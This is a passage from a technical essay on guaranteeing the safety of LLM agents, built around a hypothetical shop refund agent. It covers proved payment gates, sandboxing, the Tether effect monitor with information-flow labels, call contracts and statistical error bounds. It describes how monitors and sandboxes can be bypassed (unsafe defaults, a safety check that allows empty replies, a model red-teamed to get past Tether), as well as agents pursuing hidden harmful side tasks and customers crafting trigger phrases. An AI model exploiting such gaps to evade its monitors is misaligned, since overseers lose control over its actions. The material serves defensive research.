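(Here *v*ᵢ is the step.) *LLMExec* assumes that the model succeeds at each small step. This is nearly the opposite of the arbitrary-output assumption, under which the refund gate's proof holds even if the model does everything wrong. If one postcondition is "the amount is what the customer is owed", a proof that uses *LLMExec* assumes the model gets the amount right, which is what the shop is worried about. Such a proof can show that a plan of work is coherent, but it should not replace a gate on payments.

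Verification seems to help in building better workflows. Wang and colleagues generated candidate workflows for 50 hard software repairs and 100 questions about AI papers, and ran them with five leading models. Workflows that passed verification outperformed those that failed by 14.80% on the repairs and 9.07% on the questions. Using the diagnoses to rewrite workflows added another 7.47% on average for the repairs. A failed check means only that a workflow's description leaves something out, so the workflow may still work. Workflows with missing inputs are also likely to be careless in other ways, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the value of the proof.

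### What proofs cost now

Until recently, proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Tolmach and Klaus point out that its verification took years of expert work.

Language models have changed this within about a year. For example, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, working largely on its own for 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had started a community project with the same aim in 2024.

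Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. Claude turned such tests into proofs, covering 239 of the entry points through which the tests supply data. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

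The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines for each entry point. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines, though the two figures may count different things. In either case, people can leave the proofs to software and read only the theorems and their assumptions.

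Those assumptions limit the Anthropic result by processor, input size and environment. A proof about one processor's instructions does not carry over to another's, and a proof for inputs up to a certain size does not cover longer ones. The choice of processor also affects how much work a proof takes. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a computer-checked proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the family of processors in most PCs and servers. Leip calls x86 notably harder to model than RISC-V, a simpler design. That project combined frontier models with guidance from human experts. For any gate, proving properties of the compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler.

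People still cite a much lower figure from DafnyCOMP, a 2025 benchmark of programs that chain several functions together, on which the best model tested verified only 2%. Chains are hard because each function needs a contract strong enough for the next one to rely on, and one weak contract makes the whole proof fail. But the result is for models from 2025 or earlier. Although Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries are a different task, functions in real libraries also call one another constantly, so 2% is probably a very poor guide to what current models can do.

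Agent software is small compared with these projects. Moon and Varshney's proofs for PocketFlow took at most 3.4 million tokens per run. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the code of the company's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions (faults like the one with the two copies of the gate). Formalising code is already a very cheap way to find bugs.

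Finding bugs does not show that the remaining code is correct, because the model's formal description may differ from the program. In one test that Tolmach and Klaus describe, researchers asked Claude to formally describe how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned more or less the version of the algorithm in the appendix of the original paper. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across frontier models, such descriptions scored near 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the code.

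Mechanical translation by fixed rules is the better remedy, since engineers can correct a faulty rule once for all programs. Differential fuzzing takes less work. It runs the formal description and the real program on the same generated inputs and compares the results, which catches some mismatches but cannot prove that there are none.

An estimate for a new gate should therefore start from what people have to review, because the length of the proof hardly matters any more. For the refund agent, the list is short:

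- five conditions on a refund;
- two properties, one for the day and one for each order;
- two assumptions about the payment provider;
- the link between the formal gate and the running code, including the lock on the running total.

The last item is likely to take longest, since it involves the database and everything that can fail halfway through a payment. The shop also has to budget for changes. A new limit might only require rerunning the proof, while a new payment provider means re-examining both assumptions.

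### Matching the method to the property

The refund agent needs a deductive proof for its totals, because the limits must hold over any number of refunds and orders. The shop can add a solver check that runs whenever somebody edits the policy. It can also build a small model of two gates running at once to test the locking before anyone attempts a proof about it. A proof about workflows would be of little use, since the agent's conversations follow no fixed graph.

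| Method | Property it suits | Size it can handle | Work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver check on policies | A new policy allows nothing that the old one refused | Long lists of rules, but one request at a time | Low, if the policy language is restricted |
| Model checking | Steps happen in a safe order, even with several processes at once | Descriptions with finitely many states, sometimes only up to a fixed number of steps | Moderate: build a small description and justify it |
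| Generated and verified policy code | Each action meets stated conditions | Short functions | Low for the code, moderate for reviewing the specification |
| Workflow proofs in Lean | Each step has the inputs it needs | Whole workflows, if the model succeeds at each step | Moderate: review conditions that a model wrote |
| Full deductive proof | A limit holds over runs of any length | Gates and small agent loops, and larger programs with a great deal of computing | High: invariants, assumptions and the link to the code, though models now write much of the proof |

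## Making every effect pass through the gate

The proof about the refund agent covers only requests that reach the gate, so it depends on effect exclusivity, which security engineers call complete mediation. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a framework for combining the security controls of LLM agents, states as a proposition that if any reachable path to a protected kind of effect avoids the final check, the guarantee fails for that kind of effect, even if the checked path is correct.

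Computer-checked proofs don't remove this condition. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that Run_C(P) ⊨ C for every finite sequence P of proposed actions, so the actions its monitor lets through always satisfy the contract C. The theorem applies to a running agent only if the monitor intercepts every effect, so the paper includes the points of interception in its trusted base. Similarly, *L3M* (2026), a system with Lean proofs about agents that extend themselves, relies on the unproved behaviour of the file system for its theorem about permitted file paths.

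### Why the text of a command is not enough

The effect of the refund agent's action `refund(order, amount)` is clear from the action itself, but a command such as `python report.py` only identifies a script, which may open other files, contact a server or start more programs. Many proofs about agents rely on assumptions that exclude this problem. Wu and colleagues, for example, assume that an action has no side effects beyond those in its formal description. The monitor in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) computes the next state before a tool runs, so someone must already have described what the tool does.

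Hidden effects can also come from honest mistakes. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a script that a language model wrote to clean up the folder containing it. When a user starts the script from certain locations, one step fails and the script deletes everything the user has permission to change. The command that starts the script looks the same whether it cleans up the folder correctly or fails in this way.

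Claude Code lets users allow or forbid commands by matching their text. Anthropic's documentation calls patterns meant to limit a command's arguments "fragile", because there are many ways to write the same command. A rule against reading a file applies to Claude's own file tools and to the file commands that Claude Code recognises, but not to a Python script that opens the file. The University of Vermont warns its users that the file tools and the command line reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

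Engineers have three ways to deal with this. The strongest is to offer the model only narrow tools. If the agent has to run programs, engineers can isolate those programs from everything important. If the programs also need access to something important, the remaining option is to observe what each one does before its effects become permanent.

### Offering only narrow tools

The refund agent has only its four typed actions and cannot run programs. The shop still has to close the other routes:

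- Only the gate has the payment provider's password, and it runs on its own machine.
- A firewall stops the rest of the agent from connecting to the payment provider.
- The `lookup` tool uses a database account that can read records but not change them. Otherwise a fault in that tool could reset the totals on which the gate relies.
- The chat window shows replies as plain text.

The last item is there because displaying a reply can itself have effects, which is easy to overlook. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which proves properties of several defences, requires that displaying a reply has no effect an attacker can observe, and gives loading an image as an example of such an effect. If the chat window loaded images from web addresses in replies, `reply` could contact an outside server. The refund limits would still hold, but the shop could no longer claim that customers'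 data stayed on its own systems.

An engineer can check the first two items by trying to make a payment from the agent's machine without using the gate. The attempt should fail. This tests only the routes that somebody thought of, and no theorem shows that there are no others.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) combines narrow tools with isolation. The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sandbox whose only connection to the outside world is a set of tools named in a contract. With each call, the agent must supply a proof that the call complies with the contract, and a small program checks the proof before the tool runs. In the paper's example, the agent arranges a family's trip and needs to send a passport to a consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and sends it only to an approved recipient. Because the agent never sees the passport's contents, it cannot copy them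 into another message.

This guarantee depends on an accurate description of each tool. Let E(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that running a tool on input *i* from state *s* can really lead to state *s*′, and let D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that the formal description includes this possibility. For every permitted call, the proof assumes

E(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⇒ D(*i*, *s*, *s*′)

The description may include states that never occur, but it must include every state that does, even one that lasts only a moment during the call. A description of `refund` with only the outcomes "paid" and "failed" would omit the case that broke the faulty gate with the late log entry, in which the provider pays but its reply never arrives.

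### Isolating the process

A coding agent is of little use if it cannot run code, but the operating system can limit which files and servers a program can reach, whatever command started it. Claude Code has a sandbox that does this, and every program that a sandboxed command starts inherits the same limits. Anthropic explains that the sandbox has to restrict both files and the network, because an agent with open network access could send out private files, and one with unrestricted file access could change the system to regain network access.

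A sandbox controls files and connections, so it cannot apply a limit of $100 per order. The proved gate can apply the limit, but it cannot stop a program that never contacts it. Suppose the shop wants its agent to run scripts that calculate refund statistics. It could add `run(command)` after all, provided that every command runs in a sandbox with a copy of the records, no network and no password. The new row in the induction table would then read "same" in all three columns, assuming the sandbox works.

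That assumption depends on the settings. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. A command that fails inside the sandbox may also run outside it if the user gives permission. Both defaults are reasonable for a programmer who is watching the screen, but either would invalidate a claim of effect exclusivity. Administrators can turn both off. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in file tools follow the permission rules instead, and when Claude operates the screen, it uses the user's real desktop.

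Isolation is also coarse. Suppose an agent may read a confidential file and may upload reports to a website. A sandbox that allows both cannot detect whether a report contains the confidential data.

### Running each command on trial

*Tether*, which Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in November 2026, addresses this case by running every command on trial:

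1. The command runs in a disposable layer on top of the file system. It sees the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
2. A tracer records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a server.
3. A proxy, which is a program that all network traffic passes through, holds each outgoing request.
4. A component called Isolate translates the recorded calls and requests into abstract actions, such as "copy this file to that one".
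5. A monitor written in Lean checks the abstract actions against a policy. If it allows them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it throws the layer away.

The disposable layer follows the design of `try`, a tool that Lamprou and colleagues built for inspecting a program's changes before applying them. Five scripts from a language model ran 1.1 to 1.9 times slower under `try`. Lamprou and colleagues designed it to protect against accidents and excluded programs that deliberately attempt to bypass it. Tether's threat model assumes that an attacker may control the agent, so its guarantee requires stronger isolation than `try` is designed to provide.

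Network requests are harder to handle than files because a request cannot be taken back once sent. The proxy therefore has the monitor decide on each request while the command is still running, based on the actions so far. If the monitor allows an upload and then refuses a later step of the same command, Tether can discard the file changes but not the upload. For the same reason, a trial run could not replace the refund agent's gate, which has to decide before the payment request is sent.

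### Eleven abstract actions

A single command can make thousands of system calls. Isolate reduces them to sequences of eleven kinds of action:

| What happens | Abstract actions |
|---|---|
| Data reaches the model | `read`, `recvNet` |
| The agent changes a file | `write`, `create`, `delete` |
| Data moves into a file without reaching the model | `copy`, `concatenate`, `downloadNet` |
| Data leaves over the network | `sendNet`, `uploadNet` |
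| A program gains administrator rights | `escalatePrivilege` |

When a program writes to a file, Isolate counts how many other files the program has read. It records a `write` if the program has read none, a `copy` if it has read one, and a `concatenate` if it has read several. Isolate does not compare the contents, so if a script reads `a.txt` and then writes only today's date to `b.txt`, Isolate still records a copy from `a.txt` to `b.txt`. This rule causes some false alarms, but without it Tether could miss a real transfer.

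### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and updates the labels as the data moves. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to work by Denning in 1976. Tether's policies give each file a level of confidentiality (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) and mark it as Trusted or Untrusted. When data from two sources mixes, the result takes the stricter value of each part. The symbol ⊔ stands for this operation:

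(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted)

In the paper's main example, an agent may read a company's inventory, `servers.csv`, and may upload status reports to a website. The inventory is Sensitive and the report starts out Public. A simplified policy allows an upload only if the file is Public.

| Step | Command | Label of `report.txt` | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload `report.txt` | Public | Allowed |
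| 2 | Copy `servers.csv` to `report.txt` | Becomes Sensitive | Allowed |
| 3 | Upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | Refused |

The first and third commands are identical, so no rule based only on the command could allow one and refuse the other. OpenShell's policies don't track where a file's contents came from, so they would allow both.

The label changes in step 2 because of the rule for copying a source file *s* to a destination *d*:

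σ(*d*) := σ(*s*) ⊔ loc(*d*)

Here σ(*x*) is the label of the contents of *x*, and loc(*d*) is the label of the folder that contains *d*. The old label of *d* does not appear on the right because copying replaces the old contents. If the folder's label was Public and the agent later copied a public template over the report, the report would become Public again.

The same rule handles longer chains. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file to the report, the Sensitive label follows the data through both steps. A monitor that only searches a log of past events needs a separate pattern for each possible chain. With *m* kinds of copying and chains of up to *k* steps, it needs *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns. With three kinds of copying and chains of up to three steps, it needs 39, and a chain of four steps would match none of them.

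The model's context, all the text it has received so far, has a label, T. When the agent reads a file *r*, T becomes T ⊔ σ(*r*). When it writes from its context to a file *r*, the file's label becomes σ(*r*) ⊔ T. Copying leaves T unchanged, because the data never enters the model's context.

This treatment of the model is pessimistic, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that there is currently no better option. Nobody can work out which inputs influenced which part of a model's output, so the output has to carry the labels of all its inputs. Nearly all data then ends up with the strictest label, which the paper calls "label explosion". None of Tether's eleven actions lowers T. Under the full policy, once the agent has read a Sensitive file, it cannot upload even an unrelated public file to an outside website.

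One remedy, described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), is to have a quarantined model like CaMeL's read the risky data instead of the planning model, so that the planning model's label stays low. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much of the original information an output carries. Such labels would cause fewer needless refusals, but a guarantee based on estimates would be weaker.

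### What the Lean proofs cover

The researchers proved four properties of the policy language:

- If a rule refuses an action, adding more permissive rules cannot make the policy allow it.
- If a policy requires a second policy, it can never allow an action that the second one refuses.
- The order of the rules does not affect the decision.
- A refused action leaves every label unchanged, along with the agent's level of privilege.

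These properties rule out surprises when people combine policies, but even a policy that allowed everything would satisfy them. The researchers therefore also proved seven invariants of the 24-rule policy used in their experiments. For example, if the agent starts without Secret data, no Secret data ever reaches the model, and Sensitive data can be sent out only to local machines and the application's own services. A language model helped write the proofs, and Lean checked them. The invariants hold for sequences of abstract actions, however long.

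### Results on two benchmarks

The evaluation used recorded runs from MonitoringBenchHonest, a benchmark of system administration tasks, and LinuxArena, a benchmark of software work in ten realistic environments. In harmless runs the agent did only its main task, and in harmful runs it also pursued a harmful side task. The researchers replayed the recorded commands through Tether. For comparison, they gave the same runs to Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) judges each command. They tried Auto Mode with its default rules and with Tether's policy.

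| Benchmark and monitor | Harmful runs blocked | False alarms on harmless runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest, Auto Mode | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest, Auto Mode with policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena, Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena, Auto Mode | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
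| LinuxArena, Auto Mode with policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Auto Mode with the policy raised fewer false alarms than Tether on LinuxArena, but it missed harmful runs on both benchmarks. Many of Tether's 74 false alarms are debatable. In 50, the agent edited a protected file that it had not been asked to change, and in seven it contacted a server that was not declared for the task. The researchers think Tether was right to refuse these. The other 17 came from ordinary searches that opened every file in a folder, including confidential ones, so Tether had to treat the agent as having read them all.

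The perfect score covers only runs that the researchers could replay and that fell within Tether's scope, meaning that every action ran in the foreground and Tether could trace and model it. Among the replayable runs outside that scope, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena depended on the meaning of some content, such as whether a change to a permitted file was harmful, which no monitor of effects can decide. Others involved background processes or databases, which Tether does not yet follow in detail. A stricter policy that forbids both would intercept a further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, but would also stop legitimate uses. The paper gives these figures only as percentages, so it is unclear what share of all harmful runs the 344 blocked runs represent.

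The false alarm rates may also be higher on unfamiliar kinds of work, because the researchers refined the policy, with a language model's help, by testing each version on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones. They set each task's permissions from its main description, without using the harmful side tasks. Even at the measured rates, most alarms in practice would be false because attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand were harmful, a false alarm rate of 4.7% would produce about 47 false alarms for every real attack. How much these disrupted work would depend on how often the agent could still finish its task.

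### The trusted base and the tested translation

Tether's guarantee depends on several unproved parts:

- the core of the operating system;
- the tracer that records system calls;
- the software that provides the disposable layer;
- the network proxy;
- Isolate's translation into abstract actions;
- Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime.

The researchers exclude flaws in the operating system's core and escapes from the sandbox from their work. The starting labels also have to be right. If somebody marks the inventory as Public, the agent can upload it without violating any theorem.

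The translation is the part most specific to Tether. If Isolate misses a copy, the destination keeps a label that is too low, and the monitor may allow an upload it should refuse. Proving that this never happens would require a formal description of every way Linux can move data, including pipes between programs, links between files and transfers inside the operating system. Even then, system calls alone do not always show which data a program used. Isolate therefore makes cautious guesses, and Tether blocks some mechanisms it cannot trace, such as shared memory.

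The researchers tested the translation by fuzzing instead of proving it correct. Their software generates a plan of file operations and works out the correct labels directly from the plan. It then turns the plan into a real script, choosing a random method for each transfer, and runs it through Isolate. If the final labels or the monitor's decision differ from what was expected, the translation has a bug.

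They also told a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to try to get past Tether on ten tasks in a simulated environment. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the researchers fixed the gaps. One gap involved hard links, which give the same file two names. Such a fix closes a specific gap for good, whereas a model that judges commands may still fail on similar cases after its prompt is reworded. But ten tasks are too few to show that no gaps remain. The refund agent avoids this uncertainty because it runs no programs, so the shop doesn't need to translate system calls.

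## Narrowing the model's task and bounding its errors

The gate limits how much the model's mistakes can harm the shop, but it doesn't affect how often the model makes them. So engineers also give the model a smaller job and measure how often it gets that job wrong.

### A narrower task for the refund agent

Until now the refund agent's model has run the whole conversation, deciding whether to accept a complaint, how much to offer and what to write. Suppose the shop instead uses the model only to classify the complaint. The customer picks an order from a list and describes the problem, and the model returns one of four labels: `damaged`, `missing`, `unwanted` or `other`. Ordinary code then handles the complaint. If an item is damaged or missing, the code works out the amount from the shop's terms and sends `refund(order, amount)` to the gate. If the item is unwanted, the code sends the standard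 return instructions. It passes everything else to a member of staff. The proof about the gate still holds, because it covers every sequence of typed actions, regardless of what produces them.

This makes the model's errors much easier to measure. The model now has four possible outputs instead of countless possible replies and amounts, and its inputs are similar because each is a short complaint about one order. Staff can also write down the right answer for each message in advance. That answer concerns only what the message claims, so if a customer lies about a broken kettle, the right label is still `damaged`.

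### Instructions, checks and missing capabilities

An engineer can restrict the model to its four labels by asking for them in the prompt, rejecting any other reply in code, or making other replies impossible. In the last case, the software that generates the reply excludes every token (a word or piece of a word) that doesn't continue one of the labels.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these levels of constraint prompt-only, code-checked and capability-bound. A prompt-only constraint fails whenever the model errs or follows a planted instruction. A code-checked constraint fails only if the check has a bug. The model cannot break a capability-bound constraint because it lacks the means. For example, it cannot specify a bank account when it calls `refund`, because `refund` has no field for one.

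To find out which levels developers use, Weng and colleagues studied 40 popular open-source agents, including the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI. They found 496 places where the programs call a model, then had four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol analyse each one. The first agent described what the call had to achieve. The second saw only that description and derived the constraints the call needed. The third read the code and listed the constraints the program had, and the fourth compared the two lists. This separation serves the same purpose as Moon and Varshney's information barrier. Human reviewers checked all or a sample of the results from every step.

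Of the 5,017 constraints in the programs, 70.5% were code-checked, 7.6% were capability-bound and the remaining 22% or so were prompt-only. In 268 cases, developers relied on the prompt for a rule about the form of the reply that code could easily have checked, such as a limit on the length of a list.

Code checked 82% of the calls both before and after the model ran, but only 5.3% of the calls met every constraint the second agent had listed as needed. The most common fault was a check that covered only some values or paths. Programs included a capability-bound constraint for only 25% of the calls that needed one.

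The programs are less dangerous than these figures suggest, because the missing constraint would have blocked or narrowed a workable attack in only 114 of the 1,697 gaps. Those 114 gaps amounted to 60 distinct faults, and the researchers triggered 38 of them. Small code changes stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and left no working variant in 23 of them. Labelling untrusted text in the prompt was less reliable, helping in one of the two cases where it could have made a difference.

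### A contract on one call

Engineers can collect the constraints on a call into a typed contract, as Leoveanu-Condrei (2025) does in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*. ("DbC" stands for design by contract, an older method in which programmers state what each piece of code requires and promises.) For the refund agent's call, the contract could look like this:

1. **Precondition.** The message contains text, is no longer than 2,000 characters and concerns an order that belongs to the logged-in customer.
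2. **Output type.** The model returns one of the four labels and a quotation from the message that supports it.
3. **Semantic check.** The quotation appears word for word in the message.
4. **Retry.** If the output fails, the program asks again, up to twice, and includes the earlier error messages in the prompt.
5. **Fallback.** If the last attempt fails, the program uses the label `other`, and a member of staff takes over.

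The fallback needs the most care. Leoveanu-Condrei's software always finishes by running the program's original method, even if the contract has failed, and that method may return either a safe default or the model's raw output. Returning the raw output keeps the program running but passes an unchecked value to the next step. Weng and colleagues found a similar weakness in Gemini CLI's optional safety check, which asks a model whether a tool call complies with a policy. Five of the six paths through the check's code allow the call, including those for an empty or unreadable reply.

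Leoveanu-Condrei also estimates a success probability for each contract, the share of runs in which every check passes. To simplify the estimate, the paper multiplies the pass rates for separate groups of checks as if they were independent. If two groups each pass 90% of the time, the product is 81%, but the true joint rate could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. Counting the runs in which every check passed is safer. Even that count only measures how often outputs pass the checks, and an output can pass them all and still be wrong.

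### The right type with the wrong meaning

Suppose a customer writes, "My kettle is fine, but the one you sent my sister was broken when it arrived." The model should return `other`, but it returns `damaged` with the quotation "was broken when it arrived". The contract accepts this output because the label is on the list and the quotation appears in the message, so the customer gets a refund for a working kettle.

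Code can catch some errors of this kind. Weng and colleagues describe JARVIS, a general-purpose agent that has a model choose a tool from a list of candidates. In all five test runs, the model named a tool that was in the full catalogue but not on the list. Comparing its answer with the list would have caught the error. A check like that can't catch the mistake about the sister's kettle, because recognising it requires understanding the sentence, which is the task the shop gave the model. VeriMAP's checks on subtasks accept some wrong answers for much the same reason.

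When a quotation fails its check, the model tries again and may find one that passes while keeping the wrong label. The shop should therefore test the whole call, including retries and the fallback, by comparing the final label with the correct one.

### From 600 clean tests to a bound

Let *p* be the true error rate, the share of all incoming messages that the model would label wrongly. If *n* tests are independent, the probability that the model gets every one right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

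(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Suppose staff label 600 messages drawn at random from those the agent receives, and the model agrees with every label. The upper bound on the model's error rate is then 3/600, or 0.5%, because a model with a higher error rate would match all 600 labels less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, but 600 tests are too few to establish that. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 tests without an error, and a bound of 0.01% requires about 30,000.

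If the model makes *k* errors, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer errors would have a probability of 5%:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tests out of *n*. The formula gives the exact bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Statistical software computes this bound as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*.

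| Errors in 600 tests | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 0.17% | 0.79% |
| 3 | 0.50% | 1.29% |
| 6 | 1.00% | 1.96% |

Many papers give a two-sided interval instead, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Its upper end is the *p* at which *k* or fewer errors would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower end is the *p* at which *k* or more would. With three errors in 600 tests, the interval runs from 0.10% to 1.45%. With no errors, it runs from 0 to 0.61%, so the rule of 3/*n* applies only to the one-sided bound.

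Passing all 600 tests is difficult because the model needs a true error rate of about 0.12% to have a 50% chance of doing so. Published results for other tasks are much worse. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tried to certify open models at several target error rates. With one of its methods, 47 of the 51 certifications at strict targets came from producing JSON, a standard data format. Classification and question answering yielded almost none at targets of 10% or below. A frontier model sorting short complaints into four groups should do better, but a small set of labels doesn't guarantee a low error rate.

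### What the tests have to be like

The calculation assumes that the test messages are a random, independent sample of the messages the agent will receive. Messages that the engineers invent don't meet this assumption, even if they look realistic. Neither would 600 messages from thirty customers who each repeat the same complaint, because they aren't independent. If the model also saw earlier turns of a conversation, the shop would have to sample and count whole conversations.

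The engineers must also avoid using the test messages to write or revise the prompt. If they find an error, reword the prompt and rerun the same 600 messages, passing without errors no longer supports the bound, and they need new messages. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses separate data for writing prompts, certifying them and evaluating the final choice. It also corrects for trying several prompts, since the best of many may have done well by chance. With 20 candidates, each must pass at a level of 0.05/20, or 0.25%, so 600 tests without errors give a bound of about 1.0% instead of 0.5%.

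The bound applies to the average error rate across all messages, so the rate for one group of customers can be higher. Suppose 2% of the shop's customers write in Portuguese, so that the sample contains 12 Portuguese messages. Even with no errors in those 12, the upper bound on the error rate for Portuguese messages is 22%. To get a tighter bound for these customers, the shop has to test more of their messages separately.

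The reference labels can be wrong too. Two staff members should label each message without seeing each other's answers. A second model would be cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

### Methods that certify a model's outputs

Counting errors treats the model as a closed box. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, look at the probabilities inside it. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. BEAVER uses these numbers to bound the probability that the response to one particular prompt has a required property:

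1. It starts with an empty response, which has probability 1.
2. It takes the most probable unfinished response and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token.
3. When a response is complete, a checking program accepts or rejects it.
4. The lower bound is the total probability of the accepted responses, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the rejected ones.

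The bounds are valid whenever the procedure stops, and they tighten as it continues. Suppose the refund agent's model assigns a probability of 94% to the correct label for a message, `damaged`, and the wrong labels BEAVER has examined so far add up to 4%. The chance of a correct label is then between 94% and 96%, with no sampling error. If each label is a single token, this takes one run of the model, while sampling would need well over a thousand runs for similar precision.

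The researchers compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples responses, using 300 prompts per task and five open models. They called a prompt risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of breaking the rule. On a test for toxic language, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the sampling verifier did. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER certified 281 and the sampling verifier 52. BEAVER needs access to the token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Its results hold for fixed model weights and for sampling at the standard temperature of 1. The number of runs it needs grows quickly with the length of the response, and the responses in these tests had at most 32 tokens. This is another reason to ask a model for a short label instead of a full letter.

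*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) deals with harmful outputs that are too rare for ordinary sampling to find. The lower bound on their probability usually stays at zero, but steering generation towards harmful text gives a higher lower bound that is still valid. Such a bound can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe.

Certification can also cover conversations. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) presents C3LLM, which links questions on related subjects in a graph and samples sequences of questions from it. GPT-4o judges whether the replies are catastrophic, and the exact two-sided interval converts the number of failures into a range for the failure rate. With 50 conversations per scenario, the typical interval for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime was 72.1% to 93.5% when some questions carried a jailbreak, a text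 meant to defeat the model's safety training. For Amazon's Nova Premier it was 0 to 7.1%, which is what the formula gives for no failures in 50. Even with no failures, 50 conversations are far too few to show that a model is very safe, though they are plenty to expose a very unsafe one.

All these results depend on which prompts the researchers sample, and that choice is often hard to find in scripts written for one study. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for stating it explicitly. A Lumos program describes how to assemble random scenarios, sends each one to the model, has an external judge score the response and computes the interval. In one example, the program generates 200 pictures of a clear road from a driving simulator and asks a model whether a right turn is possible. The correct answer is always yes. For Qwen2-VL, a small model that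 reads images, the interval for the share of correct answers was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain.

### New conditions and hostile customers

The rain shows the main weakness of every bound in this section. Someone who had certified Qwen2-VL only in clear weather would have had a correct interval that became useless when the weather changed. Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the situations they cover. The weakest cover the tested inputs, stronger ones cover a stated distribution of inputs, and the strongest cover every possible action. The refund agent's 0.5% belongs in the middle of this ranking, and the proof about its gate belongs at the top.

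The shop can manage ordinary changes, such as starting to sell furniture or getting a new version of the model from its supplier. A new version needs a new set of tests before it goes live. If the messages change, as they may when the shop sells new products, staff can label a random sample every week and compare the error rate with the original bound. This detects a problem only after it has affected some customers, and a small weekly sample will miss a small rise in errors.

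Hostile customers are a harder problem because they can word their messages to cause errors. Suppose a certain odd phrase always makes the model answer `damaged`, and one ordinary message in 100,000 contains it. The 600 tests would almost certainly miss the phrase, but a customer who found it could cause the error every time.

Customers can also keep trying to fool the model. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 39% of the time. Jawad and colleagues measured this effect on models that screen inputs for attacks. A prompt written by an ordinary optimiser missed about a third of attacks on the first try and 80% when the attacker had a hundred tries. A prompt certified to miss at most 10% of attacks stayed at or below 7% through a hundred tries. But the certificate covers only single attempts, so nothing guarantees that result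 against a cleverer attacker.

Some protections don't depend on who writes the message:

- The gate's limits hold for every sequence of actions, provided that no route leads around it.
- The model can return only a label, so no message can make it reveal another customer's address or choose where the money goes.
- Code can limit each order to three attempts, after which the case goes to staff. At 0.5% per independent attempt, that keeps the chance of success by repetition to about 1.5%, though it does nothing against a phrase that works the first time.

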